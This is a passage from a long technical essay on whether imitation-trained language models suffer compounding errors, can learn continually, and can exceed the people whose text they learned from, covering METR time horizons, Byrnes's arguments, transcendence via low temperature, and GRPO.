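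Even if both assumptions hold, a long answer is still likely to be correct if the error rate e is low enough. An answer has an even chance of being correct at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), which is about 693 tokens for e = 0.001 and 6,931 for e = 0.0001. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude that small gains in accuracy per step, which hardly show on short tests, can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

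### Uneven errors and repairs

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, such as those that commit a proof to one method. If a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens, each with a 0.1 percent chance of error, and errors in the other tokens are harmless, the answer will be correct about 90 percent of the time.

But most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors rather than from their uneven distribution. If the average error rate over all 10,000 tokens is still 0.1 percent, each of the 100 key tokens must have an error rate of 10 percent. The answer is then correct only 0.003 percent of the time, slightly less than when the errors are spread evenly. So key tokens weaken LeCun's argument only if the rate of serious errors is much lower than his e.

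Repairs make a bigger difference. Suppose an answer that has gone wrong has a probability c of getting back on track at each token. If s_n is the chance that it is on track after n tokens, then

s_n = (1 − e) s_{n−1} + c (1 − s_{n−1})

If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each token and a chance c of recovering from one, its chance of being on track at a given token eventually settles at c/(c + e). *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves that the same expression is an upper limit whenever the chance of recovery is at most c. With e = 0.001 and no recovery, the chance of success falls to zero, as LeCun says. With c = 0.01, it levels off at about 91 percent, even though the average mistake lasts for 100 tokens.

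Whether a model can repair a mistake depends on the task. It can fix a wrong line in a program before anyone runs it, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

### What the theory of imitation predicts

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before it arose in language models. A program that learns to steer by copying a careful driver is trained only on views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it faces a situation the driver never demonstrated, so it may steer badly and drift farther.

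Ross and Bagnell analysed the worst case in 2010. Suppose the imitator has a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each step as long as it stays in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. In a run of 100 steps, it gets about 5 wrong on average. In a run of 200 steps, it gets about 19 wrong, because a first mistake is more likely and more steps usually follow it. While mistakes are rare, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the length of the run.

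One remedy is to let the imitator act and have the teacher show what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. If the teacher can always recover from a bad step with little added error, the total error grows only in proportion to length. For a language model, this would mean asking people to write good continuations of the model's flawed drafts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that recorded examples alone can do much better than the older analysis suggested. Their result is for training on log loss, the −log p penalty used in pretraining. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's average score falls short of the teacher's by at most

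8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete examples, R is the highest possible total score, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the examples. With a million candidate models, 10,000 examples, a top score of 1 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.015, whether each example has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

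The proof depends on comparing whole runs. Until the imitator and the teacher first disagree, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss adds up over a whole run, so lowering it makes the imitator's runs resemble the teacher's, including those it produces on its own.

This is consistent with LeCun's formula, but it removes the reason to hold e fixed as n grows. Longer examples contain more steps to learn from, so the same number of examples can give a lower error rate per step. To keep the chance of any error at 5 percent, e has to fall from about 0.005 percent at 1,000 tokens to about 0.0005 percent at 10,000.

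The guarantee applies only if the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and the total score does not grow with length. A single mark for the whole answer meets the second condition, but points for every step do not. If the teacher's choices vary, as a writer's do, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the shortfall. Results for small language models mostly agreed but were less clear.

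Above all, some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. Yudkowsky's examples make this hard to believe for human text.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this condition fails. It uses squared Hellinger distance to measure how far a model's probabilities for whole texts are from the teacher's. Next-token training can produce a model whose distance from the teacher exceeds the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the text's length. For example, if the best candidate's distance is 0.0001, training on 1,000-token texts could produce a model with a distance of around 0.1.

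Every training goal that sums a penalty over tokens has the same weakness, so changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. A different statistical method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for one simple class of models, no efficient method can entirely remove the growth in error if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

LeCun's conclusion is therefore possible in theory but not inevitable. The negative results show that errors grow for some teachers and some model classes, but nobody has shown that this happens when the teachers are people and the models are transformers. Also, when a model departs from what a person would have written, its output matches human output less closely, but its answer may be just as good.

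### A wrong turn at the first step

Some failures on long outputs look like accumulated error but have another cause. In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers to find paths in star graphs, which have a centre and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model received the connections in random order and the end point of one arm, and had to write the path from the centre to that point.

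During training, the models were always given the correct path so far, so nearly every next point was easy to predict: it was the one connected to the point before. Only the first step out of the centre required working out which arm led to the goal. The models learned to follow the connections but guessed the arm, so with five arms they found the correct path about one time in five.

The models failed at a single key token and would have failed there on a short arm too, so the failure did not come from accumulated errors. They succeeded when they learned to write the path backwards from the goal, which makes every step a lookup. The result shows that next-token training can fail to teach a step that requires planning, even when the transformer could carry out a method that works. It is weaker evidence about a model that writes intermediate steps, because such a model can trace the path back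 from the goal before answering.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested accumulation more directly with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

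The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct record, so length alone was not a problem for them, but they also did worse as the errors increased.

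LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was therefore wrong for these models, and the dependence between errors makes the problem worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the effect, as an illustration not fitted to data. If the error rate starts at q and each earlier error adds c to it, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the error rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.27 percent at step 100 and 2 percent at step 300.

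An ideal predictor of human text would produce the same pattern, because a wrong answer suggests a careless writer. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models continue the record in the most likely way. If so, better prediction won't remove the effect.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in one turn. Even the largest models failed beyond six numbers without intermediate steps, but with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is easier than most long tasks because the order doesn't matter.

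### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and the horizon measures their difficulty, not how long the model works.

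*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task to succeed half the time, LeCun's formula requires an e of about 0.0007 percent. So either serious errors are extremely rare or the agent repairs many of them.

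METR's data are also evidence against independent errors. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If every minute of a task carried the same independent risk, GPT-5 would succeed on about 63 percent of attempts at 90-minute tasks and 40 percent at three-hour tasks. METR usually makes six attempts per task, and all six would succeed on at most 7 percent of tasks between these lengths. But GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. So for many tasks, the outcome depends on whether the model can do that particular task rather than on chance errors.

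In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily after that. This is another departure from the simple picture in which a longer task is just a short one with more chances to go wrong.

The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

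In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and progress still looks exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

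The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that the 80 percent success horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data on its internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

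### Where self-correction comes from

Agents can often correct their mistakes because they get feedback from their environment. For instance, when a program fails a test, the agent can read the error message and try again. This feedback makes the agent more likely to fix its mistakes, but doesn't change how often it makes them.

The agent still has to respond well to the message, and human text contains some examples of this. Programmers post failed attempts and fixes, and speakers correct themselves in transcripts. But writers remove most of their mistakes before publishing, and seldom make the kinds of mistakes a model makes. A model that only imitates writers can also be expected to leave some errors uncorrected, as they do.

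The running-total experiment offers some evidence that later training matters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to complete the task instead of continuing the text. Researchers had proposed reinforcement learning to reduce the buildup of errors as early as 2015, because it lets a model practise on its own outputs. However, the reasoning models' input also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the input also helped models that didn't reason, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the reasoning models' better results.

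The reasoning models also did not necessarily correct any errors. The experiment counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. It therefore showed that old errors no longer caused new ones, but avoiding new errors is easier than finding and fixing old ones. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. To separate the contributions of human text and later training, researchers would have to insert the same mistakes into the work of a base model and its further-trained version, and compare how often each repairs them.

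## Whether a model can learn how people learn by copying them

Fixing a mistake mostly takes skills a person already has. Over years, people also gain new skills and ideas and use them to gain more, which researchers call *continual learning*. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a language model with fixed parameters can't learn this way, though one might expect a good enough imitator of people to do so, since human writing records the results of a great deal of continual learning.

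### Copying a learner

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. One of them was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For each screen s and each possible move a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the points that the move will eventually bring. After a move, training shifts the estimate towards a better one:

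Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the number of points just scored and s′ is the next screen. The term with "max" is the network's estimate for the best move from that screen, γ discounts later points a little, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the network estimates that a move is worth 2 points. The move scores 1 point, and the network estimates that the best next move is worth 3. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate for the first move is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.17.

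The network makes this change by adjusting its parameters, which also changes its estimates for other screens, including those it will use in the next update. In Shannon's terms, the learner is a state machine whose state is its parameters. Byrnes thinks human learning is in the same broad class, since a person's brain also changes permanently as they learn.

Suppose someone records a million of the network's moves, from its first random ones to its later skilled ones, and trains a transformer to predict each move from the moves before it. With its parameters then frozen, the transformer may play well, but the original network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, perhaps by finding strategies that appear nowhere in the recording. To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers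 it computes from its context. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, even with a context long enough for all ten million moves.

Byrnes accepts that imitation could work in principle. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every process a computer can run and discard those that fail to predict the recording. One of those processes is the deep Q network itself, including its update rule, so the imitator would converge on it and continue to learn. A transformer converges on the closest approximation its layers can express. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and that no longer relies on imitation.

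That premise is much stronger for some learners than for others. Consider a gambler with several slot machines who always plays the one with the highest value of

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where mᵢ is machine i's average payout so far, nᵢ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and t is the total number of plays. The second term favours machines the gambler has rarely tried. After 20 plays, a machine with an average of 0.6 from 15 plays scores 1.23, and one with an average of 0.5 from 5 plays scores 1.59, so the gambler tries the second.

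This rule is a real learning algorithm, but it only keeps track of two numbers per machine, and attention can compute counts and averages without replaying the game in order. A model with fixed parameters can therefore imitate it. One commenter on Byrnes's post reported training a small recurrent network to copy this rule for 50 plays, and said the network kept learning correctly up to the hundredth play.

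Another commenter put the limit for a transformer at roughly one step per layer of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters. That limit is too strict for the simplest learners. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and the penalty is the squared error, each step multiplies the weights by a matrix and adds a vector. Two such steps merge into one of the same form, so ten rounds of merging can cover a thousand steps. But a deep Q network has several hundred thousand parameters, and nobody knows how to merge its updates this way. Byrnes's argument looks sound for learners of that kind, and a brain's learning is presumably even harder to shorten.

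He distinguishes between copying what a person knows and copying how that person changes. He thinks language models can imitate an ordinary person, Joe, as he is today. They can also imitate Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because there is plenty of text by people who know the subject. But he thinks they can't imitate the process of studying, or at least not well enough to copy someone who spends years building a field that is missing from the training data.

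The argument doesn't depend on how the parameters got their values, and Byrnes also applies it to models trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the obstacle is freezing the parameters, or the transformer's design, more than imitation. In a separate exchange, a critic proposed an imitator that would keep updating its parameters during use, with an update rule fitted to the way people learn. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if the designers started from a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. Finding that family may be the hard part. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, which is tiny compared with the source code of a learning algorithm.

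### Handing a model the textbooks

People who want to give language models continual learning often propose longer contexts or better note-taking systems. Byrnes thinks these methods keep track of information without building new knowledge. He says no set of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

Byrnes considers a model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions the books don't answer directly, and would be unable to extend the subject. The subject's concepts build on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A sentence from the middle of a textbook is "gobbledygook" to a reader who knows none of this.

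A human student gets past this stage because her brain changes as she reads. After some weeks, she understands the same sentence and her own notes. If she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, since she would still have to do the learning. Byrnes thinks the model is always like the student on the first day. Its parameters never change, so it has to make sense of the whole book in a single forward pass, and then again for every token it writes.

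The obvious reply is that a model can take more steps in sequence by writing than it can in one pass. It can work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and build the next idea on it. Byrnes answers that the explanation is only more text in the context, like another page of the textbook. He accepts that a model could imitate any computer by following written steps, but says it could do so without understanding what the computer was doing.

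A subtler reply concerns the activations that a transformer stores for earlier positions, known as its KV cache. Later positions can consult them through attention, so a good representation of "matrix" could do the work of a changed parameter. The algebra supports this up to a point. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters W, and attention to an earlier explanation adds d to that input. Then

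W(x + d) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = W d xᵀ / (xᵀx)

For this input, reading the explanation has exactly the same effect as changing W by ΔW. But ΔW depends on x, so the model has to produce a suitable change for each new input, and the effect ends when the explanation leaves the context. Training instead makes one change that applies to every later input.

Byrnes objects that what layer 7 computes at one token can't reach layer 4 at a later token, except through the words the model writes. If the model needs 20 layers to form an idea of matrices from the textbook, anything that builds on that idea has to happen above layer 20, and a long enough chain of concepts will use up all the layers. The defender of written notes replied that a well-chosen explanation could let the model form in a few early layers an idea that first took many. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations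 that suit its own early layers, and to look for a better one when it fails to understand.

Both sides describe the transformer correctly but disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. Byrnes says no text could, but he gives no proof. The theorems on chain of thought don't settle the question, because they show only that a suitable series of steps exists for a given computation, not that a model could discover those steps for a subject it has never seen. The defender conceded that current models are bad at this and that the process might be "really messy and extremely inefficient".

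One commenter objected that Byrnes's argument, if made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that do eight hours of skilled programming, which involves learning an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes denied that these tasks require a model to learn anything. He argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates with a century of reading day and night, could do them by recombining what they already knew. That may be right, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary tasks, since he can attribute nearly any success to something in the training data. Byrnes also cited the lack of useful new concepts in AI mathematics, but AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so this is now weaker evidence for his view.

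### Do imitators learn to learn?

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an experiment similar to Byrnes's Breakout example. They recorded the full training histories of reinforcement learning agents, including the early failures, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The transformer then improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks, even though its parameters were frozen. They took this as evidence that it had learned the agents' learning algorithm.

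Sam Marks disputed this the same year in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. One of the tasks, Dark Room, puts the agent in a 9-by-9 grid and rewards it for reaching a hidden goal. The goal stays in the same square across attempts, and a "new task" only moves it to a different square. The agent can therefore succeed simply by returning to the square where an earlier attempt earned a reward, or wandering if none has. The model only has to learn from its context which of 81 squares holds the goal, which is about 6.3 bits of information.

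Laskin and colleagues had also trained a transformer only on the runs of expert agents, and it did much worse on new tasks. Marks explains that the experts always reached the goal, so their recordings contained no examples of what to do after a failure. This transformer probably went to some square from its training data over and over. Its poor results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the value of seeing an agent learn. Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room learned a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to open boxes. When he returned to the question about two years later, he still expected such learning to be a "rounding error" compared with ordinary training.

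Later researchers varied the tasks far more. In one project, they scrambled the inputs and actions at random so the transformer couldn't rely on a fixed layout. In another, they trained a transformer called OmniRL on many randomly generated decision problems. A commenter on Byrnes's post offered these as counterexamples and said OmniRL could adapt to standard benchmark tasks unlike those it had trained on, though it didn't beat good agents trained directly on those tasks.

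Byrnes was unconvinced, arguing that someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game's final opponent may then do it in five minutes, but has learned only how to beat the opponent, not how to learn. As a better test, he proposed ending the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving. An imitator that has copied the learning process should keep improving beyond anything it saw, as the teacher would, while one that has copied only the teacher's strategies should stop improving. Byrnes had found no example of an imitator surpassing its recordings in this way in the papers he read. The commenter first thought that a graph in one of them showed this, then agreed that the transformer had probably seen later and better play than the graph included.

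If OmniRL does adapt to unfamiliar tasks, it is still a problem for the strongest version of the claim, because the rule about returning to a rewarded square would be useless on those tasks. Training seems able to produce a fairly general procedure for adapting within a context, but that procedure has not yet shown the open-ended improvement that Byrnes means by learning.

### Models that have never seen the modern world

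The linear algebra experiment needs a model with no knowledge of a whole subject, and the closest thing is a model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its training data should contain nothing about digital computers, so they tested whether models of this type could learn to program from examples.

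The models received a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and had to write a new one. They had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

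This fits Byrnes's prediction fairly well. The 1930 model did about as well as its modern twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so general weakness is unlikely to explain the whole gap in programming. But the experiment was a much harder test than Byrnes's, because it gave the model sample programs without a textbook to explain them. The model is also small by current standards, and it learned from error-filled scans. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw machine transcriptions of old books was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The steady improvement leaves open how well a much larger model could program after a full course.

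Old text also has to be free of later knowledge, which is hard to ensure. An earlier version of the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger one can give some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even a clean date limit wouldn't produce Byrnes's own experiment, because mathematicians were using matrices in the nineteenth century and someone would have to filter that subject out.

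*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes using 2,344 historical events to check whether later text leaked into a model's training data. If the model can recall events from after its cutoff date, it must have been trained on later text. If it can't, that is reassuring only if it can recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that remembers hardly any history would also pass. Likewise, when a small model fails to learn a new subject from its context, researchers need to know that it could have used the subject if the training text had included it.

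### New knowledge in the context of a large model

Another approach is to test large modern models on material they are very unlikely to have seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or adapt 500 documents containing such material, including the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language and the manual for an unknown product. Experts then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

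Models did worst, at 11.8 percent, when they had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment. Their most common failure was ignoring something in the document. Byrnes predicts a different failure, in which a model attends to the material but can't make sense of it.

The low scores also partly reflect strict marking. Each task has nearly 17 criteria on average. If an answer has to meet them all, a model with an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each one would solve only about 17 percent of tasks. The models tested are also now several generations old.

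Some newer models handle unfamiliar notation well. *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (RosettaBench, 2026) tested 16 models on programming problems in artificial languages, each made by replacing Python's vocabulary with new words. The best model scored 88 percent. Most of the others did much worse than they did in ordinary Python, and for 14 of the 16 the most common error was slipping back into Python. GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 70 percent in Python to 0.7 percent on the main test.

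The 88 percent result shows that a frozen model can learn a new vocabulary from its context and use it reliably. It doesn't test Byrnes's main claim, because the new words name familiar concepts, such as loops. His prediction is about concepts that have no counterpart in the training data and depend on one another. Even a fictional country's laws are made of familiar parts such as courts, contracts and precedents. Testing his prediction would probably require keeping a real subject out of the training data, as he proposed, or inventing one as deep.

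### Moving what a model reads into its parameters

If fixed parameters are the obstacle, the direct remedy is to change them during use. MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* describes a method that briefly trains a model on the task at hand. On difficult benchmarks, including IQ-test-style puzzles, the method raised accuracy up to sixfold over learning from the context alone. The gains were largest for tasks with structured patterns or completely unfamiliar kinds of data, where Byrnes would expect changes to the parameters to matter most.

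Other methods aim to store a long text rather than master a task. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes one by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues. They let a transformer attend to only a limited window of the text and train it on the text as it reads, so that its parameters retain a compressed form of the text that has left the window.

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, avoids the separate round of training. A second network reads a document and directly produces an adapter, a small set of changes to the language model's parameters. The changes take the form

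W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of width 8 need 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. In effect, the second network has learned to guess where many steps of training would lead. This counts against Byrnes's premise that one has to run a learning process to know its result, but only over a short distance, since absorbing one document is much less than the years of study he has in mind. Byrnes himself said that such methods don't amount to real continual learning.

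Each update to a network can also damage what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic interference. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers overestimated this problem because they studied small networks, and that it is much weaker in large pretrained models. He finds current models weakest at *cumulative* learning. For example, a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, but they don't reliably learn a new field as fast as that training should allow.

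Lampinen thinks combining existing techniques might be enough, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains on them. Alternatively, something more basic may have to change, because current systems separate what is in the context from what is in the parameters, while animals learn on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Developers have started to narrow this gap. The coding company Cursor, for example, has used users' sessions to update its model as often as every five hours.

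Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build a system with real continual learning that works by changing its parameters, so he would not count success here as a refutation. But he doubts that language models could develop new concepts in isolation and train themselves on the results. In *Machine Studying*, Li, Battle and Khattab propose a setting that comes closer to testing this than most benchmarks do. A system receives a body of text and time to prepare by any method before it receives the questions. If the subject were missing from pretraining, researchers could use the same procedure to compare a frozen model that has only its notes with one that has also changed its parameters.

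## How models come to exceed the people whose text they learned from

A model can sometimes outperform the people it learned from through imitation alone, without learning the way people do, because it imitates many people and they make different mistakes.

### Cancelling separate errors

Suppose many careless writers each get 60 percent of their sums right. Their mistakes vary, so for any given sum, each of eight wrong answers turns up 5 percent of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent. If it picks answers according to its probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the writers do, but if it always picks the most likely answer, it gets every sum right.

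Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the right answer goes from 0.6 to 0.36, and each of the eight wrong answers goes from 0.05 to 0.0025, for a total of 0.02. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 0.36/0.38, or about 95 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

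*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the teachers. It also proves that an imitator needs a low temperature to outscore its best teacher if every teacher is equally likely to have answered each question. Under that condition, an imitator's average score at a temperature of 1 is the average of its teachers' scores, so teachers who score 50, 60 and 70 percent produce an imitator that scores 60 percent.

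Lowering the temperature improves the model's ability but makes its output less like the human text it learned from, because its pages of sums no longer contain the mistakes a careless writer would make.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess. The models read the moves as text and never received the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

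At temperatures near zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95 percent against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model did better than the best players it was trained on.

Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning only from about 38 to 40 percent, but in some positions it added more than 5 percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of their blunders.

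The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too similar, and found that their choices in common positions varied less. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles an erratic 1500 player, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble an erratic 2000 player. The measurements of variety don't rule out another possibility, that such a small model has trouble playing much above 1500 without being shown the board, whichever players it learns from.

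### Combining what different people know

People also know different things, and they tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones correctly, while a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. If lawyers write 80 percent of the legal text and doctors write the other 20 percent, with the shares reversed for medical text, a model that imitates this text is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of the time, even at a temperature of 1.

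Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. They prove that an imitator of two writers, a and b, can outperform both in this way only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each writer answers a question, g is the chance that a text on that question is theirs, and E is the average over the test. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both kinds of question. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally often about everything, it would be zero and the imitator would score 60 percent.

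Abreu and colleagues tested several ways a language model could outperform its teachers. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right but made independent errors, a small model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts, but the model still became nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

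They also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for the mayor of the city where a company is based, when one expert knows the city and another knows its mayor. After training on 80,000 questions of the same form that a single expert could answer, a model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple method based on which names appear together. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its score rose above 60 percent, because each step then required only a fact that an expert had written.

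### Errors that everyone shares

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 60 percent of writers forget to carry when they add 36 and 59, the most common answer is 85. A model sampling at temperature 1 would then be wrong 60 percent of the time, and at temperature 0 it would always be wrong. Skill selection doesn't help with an error that the experts share.

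Knowledge that nobody has is even harder for a model to acquire. A model may draw a conclusion no one has drawn before if its training text contains all the pieces, as with the mayor. But Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" out of their taxonomy.

However, people can often recognise a success that they can't produce. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked people to control robots remotely on three difficult tasks, such as carrying a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. The operators succeeded at most once in ten tries, which left almost nothing to imitate, but they could easily see what went wrong. An AI coding agent then wrote rules that restricted the robot's movements, and revised them after studying the failures.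 The operators' success rate rose to between 70 and 90 percent, which gave the robots successful demonstrations to learn from. Language models can similarly improve beyond human examples if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### One step of learning from a checker

Some reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as calculations with a known result or code that has to pass tests. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, including its reasoning. The program then scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

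Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each solution's *advantage*, A, is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A is about 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

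The adjustment has to be small, because eight attempts are weak evidence about which tokens helped. For each token, the training goal is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right solution that started with a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once it passes 0.12. The process then repeats with new problems and new attempts.

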